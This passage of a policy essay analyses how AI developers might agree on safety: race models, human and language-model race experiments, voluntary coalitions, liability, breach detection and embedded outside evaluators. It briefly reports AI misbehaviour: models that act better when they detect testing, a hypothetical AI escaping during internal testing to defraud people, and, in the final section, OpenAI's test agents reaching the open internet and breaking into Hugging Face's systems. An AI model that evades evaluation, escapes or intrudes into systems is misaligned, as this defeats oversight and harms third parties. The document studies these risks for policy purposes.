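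Like Askell and colleagues' analysis, the model treats safety as all or nothing. It also assumes that someone can slow a violator down. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the agreement. A contract might require a violator to delay a release, but a fine would slow the violator only if it left less money for development.

### Who is harmed in the innovation zone

In the model, an unsafe developer risks only its own earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster costs the safe rival some or all of its earnings. With a large prize, the boundaries did not move, because the safe rival had already lost the race and had little earnings left to lose. Neither version includes harm to the public.

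Adding that harm changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose each disaster costs the public *h* times as much as the developer loses. Society then benefits from safe work if 1 > *s*(1 − *pᵣ*) − *s* *h* *pᵣ*, which means

*pᵣ* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

In the running example, the responsible developer loses $100bn and leaves its victims with $300bn of unpaid damages, so *h* is 3. With *s* at 1.5, the boundary falls from 33% to about 8%. Between those two levels, developers would gain from staying out of the agreement but society would lose, so punishing all unsafe work in that range would not be over-regulation.

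The running example's added risk of 1% would still fall in the innovation zone unless the public lost more than about 32 times as much as the developer. This threshold is so high because the model places an extremely high value on speed. Two unsafe developers win no more prize money than two safe ones, but they win it in two-thirds of the time. The model divides the prize by the number of rounds, so it counts this as a 50% gain, as if the developers could immediately start another race for an equally large prize.

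If finishing early had no value in itself, two unsafe developers would gain almost nothing from the race. With the paper's numbers, safe work would then be better for both at any risk above 1%. The case for letting developers opt out therefore depends heavily on how much anyone gains from reaching advanced AI sooner.

Pooled liability could complement an agreement here by giving developers a reason to sign at lower levels of risk.

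### How people behave in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race online. The main analysis, published in July 2026, covers 338 participants, who each played a company competing against one anonymous rival.

Safe work moved a player forward one step and unsafe work 1.5 steps. If both players worked safely in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both worked unsafely, each earned 2. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

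A winner who had worked unsafely risked losing everything they had earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. For a winner who had always worked unsafely, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had worked unsafely half the time faced half that risk.

| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were unsafe, from round 2 | Expected earnings if both always work safely | Expected earnings if both always work unsafely |
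|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

The results supported neither of the researchers' two main predictions, which they had preregistered before collecting the data. They had expected players to work more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe work.

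Players worked unsafely more often at 10% than at the higher levels. But the researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players behaved differently from the original model. South Africans also made up 67 of its 97 participants, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe work was no longer statistically significant in regressions controlling for nationality, sex, age and attitudes to risk.

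These results are a reason not to treat the evolutionary model as a forecast. When simulated players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts almost no unsafe work at a 90% risk, yet real players chose unsafe work more than half the time. The researchers could match the data more closely only by assuming that players responded weakly to earnings and often switched strategy at random.

### Rivals' moves and falling behind

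Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations. The clearest pattern was that players tended to work unsafely after their rival had done so. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one.

The paper takes its title from the claim that falling behind leads to unsafe work, but the evidence for this is weaker. In rounds that followed safe work by both players, the effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions (*p* = 0.048) but not the other (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, being further ahead was, if anything, linked to more unsafe work.

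Neither the rival's last move nor a player's position was significant at the 5% level in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered. The analysis also can't establish causes, because each player's earlier choices had influenced the rival's behaviour and the gap between the two players.

The experiment did not test liability or commitments. Nobody owed damages, and players could not sign an agreement or punish each other. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have worked more safely without competition. The researchers list liability, commitments and monitoring as subjects for future work.

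If the link to the rival's last move is real, signatories to a safety agreement might readily carry out the threat to stop being careful when a rival does. But they might also stop being careful after a single suspected breach, even if the rival had kept its promise.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models played the same two-player race. They compared the first five rounds with the human results:

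| Player | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5-nano rarely worked unsafely at any level. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven patterns of play, the human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

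It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to act as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

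Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models. In each race, every player was a copy of the same model:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

The theory predicts that adding rivals makes unsafe work more likely to spread, but neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. This is not a clean test of the theory, because adding rivals also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

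GPT-5-nano worked unsafely more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as the falling-behind explanation predicts. The pattern reversed when the researchers told it to take more risks. They think this may be because unsafe players move faster and so end up in the lead.

Han co-authored all four studies (the two theoretical papers, the human experiment and the language-model study), so they are not independent checks on one another. Neither the human nor the language-model races included agreements or penalties, so the claim that voluntary commitments would make a race safer still rests on the 2021 model.

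## Who joins, who stays out, and what seems fair

In Han and colleagues' two-developer model, either developer can prevent an agreement by refusing to sign. With five developers, four can go ahead without the fifth, which then benefits from their caution and keeps the income it earns by moving faster. Countries face the same problem with environmental treaties, because no government can make another join. Much of the research on who joins voluntary agreements therefore concerns climate policy.

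### Why voluntary agreements stay small or weak

In *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries would join a treaty if each pursued only its own interest. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out that the name is confusing because it describes who stays in a treaty, not whether members keep their promises.

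A country that leaves a treaty saves its own effort and still benefits from everyone else's. It has a reason to stay only if its departure would make the others cut back so much that it lost more than it saved. When a treaty has many members, the others can usually carry on without one of them. Members therefore leave until each remaining member is indispensable, and the group that remains may be small.

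Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would gain them little. Negotiators can also attract members by asking for less. Every country signed the Paris climate agreement, which let each one choose its own target. But according to Schmidt and Ockenfels's *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), the targets fell well short of what was needed to limit warming to two degrees.

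### How many of the five must sign

Suppose a law imposes shared residual liability on all five developers in the running example but leaves safe conduct to a voluntary agreement. Moving faster earns a developer new income without taking business from rivals. Without an agreement, all five cut safety and each loses $1bn a year. If some of them sign, the signatories keep their promise to work safely but still pay their share when a developer outside the agreement causes a catastrophe.

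| Number that sign | Yearly change for each signatory, compared with no agreement | Yearly change for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$1.25bn | +$1.5bn |
| 3 | −$0.5bn | +$2.25bn |
| 4 | +$0.25bn | +$3bn |
| 5 | +$1bn | – |

If an agreement bound its signatories however few there were, it would collapse, because any of them could gain $2bn a year by leaving. Requiring at least four signatories prevents this. If exactly four have signed, a developer that leaves ends the agreement and loses the $0.25bn a year it was gaining from it. Four is the smallest threshold that works, since three signatories would each be worse off than with no agreement. The fifth developer has no reason to join, because it gains $3bn a year outside the agreement and would gain only $1bn inside.

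If speed also takes business from rivals, the race costs each developer $4bn a year instead of $1bn. Three signatories would then gain $1bn each by going ahead, so the smallest workable threshold drops to three and two developers stay out. Although the developers have more to gain from cooperating, fewer of them need to, and with two still cutting safety, the expected harm is $8bn a year instead of $4bn.

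Running the agreement also costs money. Four signatories gain $1bn a year between them, so they could afford to spend no more than that on inspections, while all five could afford up to $5bn. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) found a similar effect in laboratory experiments. When members of a coalition could break their promises and had to pay for their own enforcement, the group provided less of the public good (something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it). They attribute this partly to cheating and partly to coalitions needing more members to be worthwhile.

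### Choosing the outsider

Each of the five developers would rather stay out while the other four sign than be one of the four signatories. If they cannot agree in advance who stays out, each might leave its decision partly to chance. With a threshold of four, a developer is indifferent between signing and staying out when each of the others signs with a probability of one third. If all five sign with that probability, at least four sign less than 5% of the time.

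With a threshold of five, any refusal ends the agreement, so developers no longer compete to be the one that stays out. Each gains $1bn a year by signing if the others do. But if four sign and the fifth refuses, the four can still gain $0.25bn each by lowering the threshold and going ahead. A developer that expects them to lower it will refuse. If they leave the threshold at five, one refusal keeps all five in the race, and the expected harm stays at $20bn a year instead of falling to $4bn.

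Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Evolution of commitment and level of participation in public goods games*, modelled groups in which some players cooperate only if a minimum number of others commit first. The best minimum was higher when the temptation to free-ride was stronger and when the agreement cost more to arrange. Players could be lenient about short agreements but did better to be strict about long ones. However, players in these evolutionary models follow fixed strategies, so they are never tempted to lower the minimum after someone has refused.

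### Would people reject a deal that lets someone free-ride?

The four could make a threshold of five believable if they disliked being exploited enough to give up their own gain. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, analysed this possibility with a standard model of fairness. In the model, a player with earnings *uᵢ* in a group of *n* loses satisfaction when others earn more:

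*Uᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the amounts by which others earn more)*

A higher *αᵢ* means the player minds more. The full model also has a term for the discomfort of earning more than others, but that term does not affect the signatories here.

In a four-member agreement among five developers, each signatory loses $0.75bn a year while the outsider makes $2bn. To each signatory, that $2.75bn gap feels like a further loss of *α*/4 × $2.75bn, or about $0.69bn × *α*. The agreement is worth only $0.25bn to each signatory, so a developer with an *α* above about 0.36 would rather have no agreement.

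Kosfeld and colleagues tested the idea at the University of Amsterdam. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute some of them to a common project. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to each player in one version of the game and 0.65 in another.

Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Those who were willing then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Members shared a cost of 2 points. Players outside the organisation could contribute nothing and still benefit.

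At the lower return, an organisation of three would give each member about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The outsider would get 44, but self-interested members should still accept this arrangement because they would gain from it. At the higher return, even an organisation of two would leave its members better off than if nobody contributed. The table gives the share of votes that ended in an organisation.

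| Players willing to join | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| Four | 69% | 91% |

At the lower return, 83% of the organisations that formed included all four players, compared with 68% at the higher return. The chance to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6 at the lower return. At the higher return, average contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

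More individuals would tolerate an outsider than these votes suggest, because one objector could block an organisation. If the three players at the lower return voted independently, a 23% success rate means each said yes about 61% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't establish that a dislike of unfairness caused the refusals. The same four people played together for 20 rounds, so a selfish player might reject an organisation of three to pressure the fourth into joining next time. Organisations were more likely to form at the higher return. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that the fairness model predicts this, but a selfish bargainer would also refuse less often at the higher return, because refusing costs more.

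Third, companies could refuse because an outsider that is $2.75bn a year better off than each signatory can spend the difference on computing power and staff. A developer might therefore reject a four-member agreement just to avoid financing a competitor's lead.

Failed negotiations may also lower contributions. At the higher return, players who had not formed an organisation contributed an average of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The difference was only marginally significant, and the groups that failed to agree may have been less cooperative to begin with.

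Governments have also been reluctant to continue with an agreement without an important member. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the treaty would succeed without American participation.

### Deposits and full membership

A deposit gives signatories something to lose. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) had players decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing their contributions. If enough players joined, members who kept their promises got their deposits back. If too few joined, all members got their deposits back and everyone contributed as they liked.

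With deposits, groups reached nearly the best possible outcome when everyone had to join the agreement. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when some players could stay out. This is unsurprising, because deposits give members a reason to comply but don't affect outsiders. In the running example, a signatory that breaks the agreement gains $2bn a year, so a deposit of more than $2bn for each year would deter it if inspectors caught every breach. The fifth developer, as an outsider, would pay no deposit and keep its $3bn.

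A later experiment suggests that deposits also help players coordinate. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that agreements could succeed even when the deposits were too small to make cheating unprofitable. Paying a deposit may reassure the other members that a player is serious. An AI developer's deposit would be less reassuring if the sum were trivial for a company of its size.

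### One common promise or many separate ones

Negotiators must also decide what kind of promise to ask for. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds in an experiment in Munich. Players in groups of four differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from a common project, and any player could refuse to negotiate. In one version, each participant made a separate commitment. In another, participants tried to agree on a list that set a contribution for each of them. In the third, each participant proposed a single minimum contribution for all participants, and the lowest proposal became binding.

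| | Separate commitments | Tailored list | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Contribution when commitments were binding | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Contribution when they were not | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The last three rows are percentages of the best level for the group, averaged over all players, including those who refused to negotiate. The first three rows come from 212 people and the last from another 152.

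The common minimum did well because it protected players from exploitation. A player who proposed a high figure never had to contribute more than the least ambitious participant, and if that participant raised its proposal, everyone else's commitment rose too. Under separate commitments, a player who promised more got nothing in return. Only 43% of negotiations over tailored lists ended in agreement, because each player preferred a list that required more of the others. When the researchers made all four players identical, tailored lists and common minimums produced almost the same contributions, 58% and 57%.

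The Munich players tolerated outsiders better than the Amsterdam players did. Participants in the common-minimum version committed to 89% of the best level on average, although nearly a fifth of players stayed out. Groups changed after every round in Munich, so players could not use a refusal to pressure an outsider into joining later. This makes it more likely that some Amsterdam players refused as a bargaining tactic. Players in Munich could also respond to an outsider by proposing less, while those in Amsterdam could only accept or reject.

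A common minimum for AI developers might require a set number of weeks of testing before each release, or a set share of computing power for safety work. Safety frameworks that each developer writes for itself resemble the separate commitments. Anthropic's policy is to recommend some measures for the whole industry without promising to take them alone. This is closer to the reasoning behind a common minimum, but rivals have no obligation to respond.

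One weakness is that the lowest proposal sets the commitment for everyone. If four developers propose eight weeks of testing and the fifth proposes none, none of the five has to test. Schmidt and Ockenfels see the same danger in negotiations among nearly 200 countries and suggest starting with a smaller "climate club" of major economies. For AI developers, that would again mean a partial agreement with a developer outside it. A number can also be a poor measure of safety, since a developer could spend eight weeks on tests that it knows its model will pass.

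### Equal shares, revenue, compute or risk

The five developers in the example are identical, so they would pay the same under any reasonable formula. Real developers differ, so suppose that these five do too, and that inspecting all of them costs $1bn a year. The shares used for this table are invented.

| Yearly payment | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power | By assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
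| Market leader | $200m | $500m | $350m | $200m |
| Second-largest developer | $200m | $250m | $250m | $150m |
| Laggard spending heavily to catch up | $200m | $100m | $250m | $300m |
| Start-up | $200m | $50m | $50m | $100m |
| Open-weight developer | $200m | $100m | $100m | $250m |

(An open-weight developer publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them.)

Start-ups have the most reason to object to equal shares. An equal charge takes a much larger part of a small company's income than of a large one's, and a start-up asked to cover $75bn of a rival's damages might have almost none of that money.

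Charging by revenue follows ability to pay, and it is the cheapest formula, or tied for cheapest, for three of the five. The leader would object that it is being charged for its commercial success and not for any danger it creates. A company could also build a dangerous model and owe very little because it had not started selling it.

A charge on computing power would cover that company. Companies that have fallen behind and are spending heavily to catch up would object, and so might a careful developer, because safety tests also use computing power. The formula would have to exempt those tests or it would discourage them. Computing power also becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable systems with less of it. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given AI capability falls to about a tenth within roughly a year.

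Only the charge for assessed risk can reward a developer for being careful. Any company would dispute a bad rating, and open-weight developers would expect to get one. Ball notes that they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often cheaply. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can always take precautions that an open-weight developer can't. Open-weight developers could reply that a risk rating leaves out how their models benefit competition and open science. In 2025, Ball judged that these benefits probably still outweighed the added risk.

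The Munich results suggest that a simple formula is more likely to succeed than individually negotiated shares. The formula need not charge everyone the same amount. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that countries might pay into a climate fund in proportion to national income or past emissions. The equivalent for AI developers would be a fixed percentage of revenue. But if all five developers had to agree, the leader could veto that formula.

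These objections are inferences from what each formula would cost. The participants in the experiments on joining and fairness were laboratory volunteers, and the researchers did not ask AI developers which division they would accept. In the Amsterdam and Munich experiments, the researchers inferred what players considered fair from their choices. Chapkovski's study of collective sanctions provides more direct evidence about fairness because it recorded participants' opinions, and most thought such sanctions unfair.

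### Do safety schemes protect incumbents?

Critics accuse leading developers of promoting safety rules to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign in these terms. The critics argue that large developers already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board committees, so a law requiring all of these would cost them little extra, while smaller rivals and open-weight developers would have to build them from scratch.

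Fixed costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue, which supports the critics. An inspection bill of $200m a year is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $50bn and 20% for one that earns $1bn. The larger developer might gladly pay its bill if the same cost kept the smaller one out of the market.

One reply is that the rules need only cover the frontier, where companies are few and mostly large. But Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover many more models, including those of smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models, though a legislature would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

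Another reply is that a voluntary scheme can be a poor way to protect a market position. In the running example, signatories make their outside competitor richer. The charge that members are protecting their position better fits compulsory rules and schemes that reserve something valuable for members, such as insurance or legal protection. Schemes with such benefits are also the most likely to attract members. But if a scheme is strong enough to make staying out painful, it can also shut out a company that wants to join and can't afford to.

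A rule can suit incumbents and still prevent disasters, so the companies' motive doesn't settle the matter either. It is more useful to check whether a small company pays more than its share of the risk. Compared with the risk formula, the start-up in the table pays twice as much under equal shares and half as much under revenue shares. A scheme based on equal shares would therefore deserve more suspicion than one based on revenue.

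### What could bring the outsider in

The fifth developer is $2bn a year better off outside the agreement, so any inducement to join has to be worth at least that much. The other four could afford to pay it, since the fifth's safety cuts cost them a total of $3bn a year. But paying rewards the company for holding out, and it gives all five a reason to hold out at the start.

A penalty for outsiders avoids that problem. Schmidt and Ockenfels mention taxes on imports from countries outside a climate club, combined with financial help for countries that join. The penalty is stronger in the American nuclear industry, where a reactor operator that left the industry's inspection body would lose its only source of the insurance it is required to carry. AI developers have no such insurer, and if a group of them denied a competitor something essential, that would raise questions under competition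 law.

Ball proposes a reward that comes from the law instead of from competitors. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one of them. That body would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an AI system that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. Ball suggests legislators could also restrict the protection to smaller incidents, for example those with less than $500m in property damage. A certificate with that restriction would offer little or no protection in the $400bn catastrophe of the running example.

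Ball's scheme needs no participation threshold, because each certified developer is protected whatever the others do. Developers that stay out get no protection, so they have much less temptation to free-ride on those that join. But how many join depends on how much they fear being sued.

The running example gives a rough idea of what certification is worth, leaving aside residual liability. Suppose that every catastrophe results from customer misuse, that courts always hold uncertified developers liable, and that certification reliably stops a developer from cutting safety. As with a negligence rule, being careful then pays only if a careful developer would still have more than a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If victims would win only 30% of their cases, the figure rises to 9%. Certification is therefore a weaker incentive where liability is weak. Developers might still pay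 something for certainty because, Ball argues, a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

Under this inducement, victims lose their right to sue for misuse. In the example, they lose up to $100bn of compensation after each catastrophe, but catastrophes become less frequent. Their expected uncompensated losses fall only if a careful developer's yearly risk is below 3%, so the exchange benefits both the developer and potential victims only when that risk is between 2% and 3%.

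Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This group penalty would fall only on companies that chose the same certifier. If four careful developers shared a certifier with a careless fifth, they could lose their protection because of the fifth, so they would have a reason to watch that developer or move to a stricter certifier. But the commission might hesitate to penalise four careful companies. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

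## Detecting and punishing breaches

In the race model, each developer learns after every round whether its rival has worked safely. Real developers work out of sight, so somebody has to look for a breach and may miss it. A developer that cares only about expected profit keeps its promise if

(chance of detection × fine) + added expected liability > gain from cutting safety.

In the running example, the gain is $3bn a year. With certain attribution after a catastrophe, cutting safety adds $1bn a year to the developer's expected liability, so the expected fine has to exceed the other $2bn. If inspectors have a 25% chance of detecting the cut beforehand, the fine must be more than $8bn. Better detection lowers that figure, and weaker attribution raises it:

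| Yearly chance of detection | Fine needed if courts always identify the culprit | Fine needed if they do so 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40bn | $54bn |
| 10% | $20bn | $27bn |
| 25% | $8bn | $10.8bn |
| 50% | $4bn | $5.4bn |
| 100% | $2bn | $2.7bn |

Harsher penalties can't make up for very poor inspection. When the chance of detection falls to about 2%, the fine needed to deter a breach is $100bn, which is everything the developer owns. Quick detection also lowers the fine needed. If inspectors catch and stop a breach halfway through the year, the developer keeps only half its gain, so the fine needed at a 25% chance of detection drops to $7bn.

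Inspectors can also accuse a careful developer by mistake. If they do so 5% of the time, keeping the promise lowers the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed $10bn to deter breaches. Each careful developer would then expect to pay $0.5bn a year for breaches it never committed, half of what the agreement is worth to it when all five comply.

### What outsiders can see

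A promise of safe conduct covers a lot of work that never reaches the public.

| What a scheme would have to observe | What a breach might look like | Who outside the developer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Starting the next model before finishing safety work on the last | Only people the developer lets in |
| Internal deployment | Giving staff a model that has not passed its tests | Only people the developer lets in |
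| Test results | Skipping a test, or publishing only the good results | Anyone can read what the developer publishes, and testers can repeat some tests on released models |
| Security | Leaving a model poorly protected against theft or escape | Hired testers and successful attackers |
| Incidents | Hiding a failure or reporting it late | Victims, if they notice |

Developers have begun to give some outsiders access to their internal models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, ran a pilot from February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI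 internally. Four competitors were thus willing to give the same outsider access, but participation was voluntary, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, which makes the results less informative. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outsiders therefore need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. It warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from this access, but the problem is real for any scheme that judges compliance by test scores.

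### Six kinds of observer

| Observer | Access | Independence | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Released products, and what they hear from staff who change jobs | They gain from a competitor's embarrassment | Under pooled liability, they may have to pay if victims prove fault |
| Hired auditors | What the client shows them | The client chooses and pays them | They want to be hired again |
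| Embedded evaluators | Continuing and close to an employee's | The developer chooses them, and sometimes pays | They could lose their access |
| Insurers | What they demand before selling a policy | Their own money is at stake, up to the policy limit | Publicity could help victims sue the insured developer |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Developers do not pay them, but can lobby them | They may want their country's developers to stay ahead |
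| Whistleblowers | Deep, but often limited to their own work | They depend on the developer for their income | They could lose their jobs and face lawsuits |

Auditors have attracted the most legislative interest. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such proposals. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around among credit-rating agencies for a favourable rating.

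Weil doubts that Ball's remedy, revoking a negligent certifier's licence, would solve this. He thinks revocation would require a public body able to second-guess technical judgments, and a government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers. His objection is weaker if the government assigns auditors to developers, since an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last client.

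Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurers verify compliance. An insurer that misjudges a developer pays for the mistake, but only up to the policy limit. If a developer in the example has a $2bn policy and cuts safety, its insurer's expected claims rise by 1% of $2bn, or $20m a year, so the insurer has no financial reason to spend more than that on detecting the cut. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

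### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer form of inspection. He asked each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These embedded evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), both in finished models and in the training process. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

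He committed Anthropic to it at once and called on governments to require it of other companies. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that the proposal needs no coordination between competitors, so it can work one company at a time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said that his company would do the same.

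Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. The comparison omits that a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle their commitments and make them public, independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move.

A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, however, was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

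According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

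Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

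METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team cannot even share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The worry has some basis, since METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

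OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they fall well short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR had proposed a broader survey.
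- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Their work may well make the models safer, but it does little to help detect a broken commitment.

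The rules on publication differ too. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, Apollo's at OpenAI, and those of an earlier pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The pilot's terms come from Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
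|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | Two, accompanied on site | Six | Six |
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments | Two reports |
| What the developer can remove | Sensitive information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can evaluators discuss the redactions? | Not independently | Yes | Yes |

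Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This gives the public a hint, but a signatory that wanted to collect a fine would need the finding itself.

Employees could fill some of the gaps if they felt safe talking. Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi does not judge whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage others from speaking to evaluators. All three researchers regard the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. As former employees in a dispute with the company, they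 are not neutral witnesses, but they know better than most what evaluators could see.

Uneven access for evaluators makes a shared commitment harder to enforce. Suppose embedded evaluators raised the chance of detecting a breach to 75% at one of the five developers, while it stayed at 25% at the other four. A fine of $2.7bn would deter the first, but deterring the others would still take more than $8bn. A scheme with a single fine would have to set it high enough to deter the developers whose breaches are hardest to detect. Legislation could make access more even, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI.

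### Who found out about the 2026 incidents, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, and that an OpenAI team noticed weeks before the break-in. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

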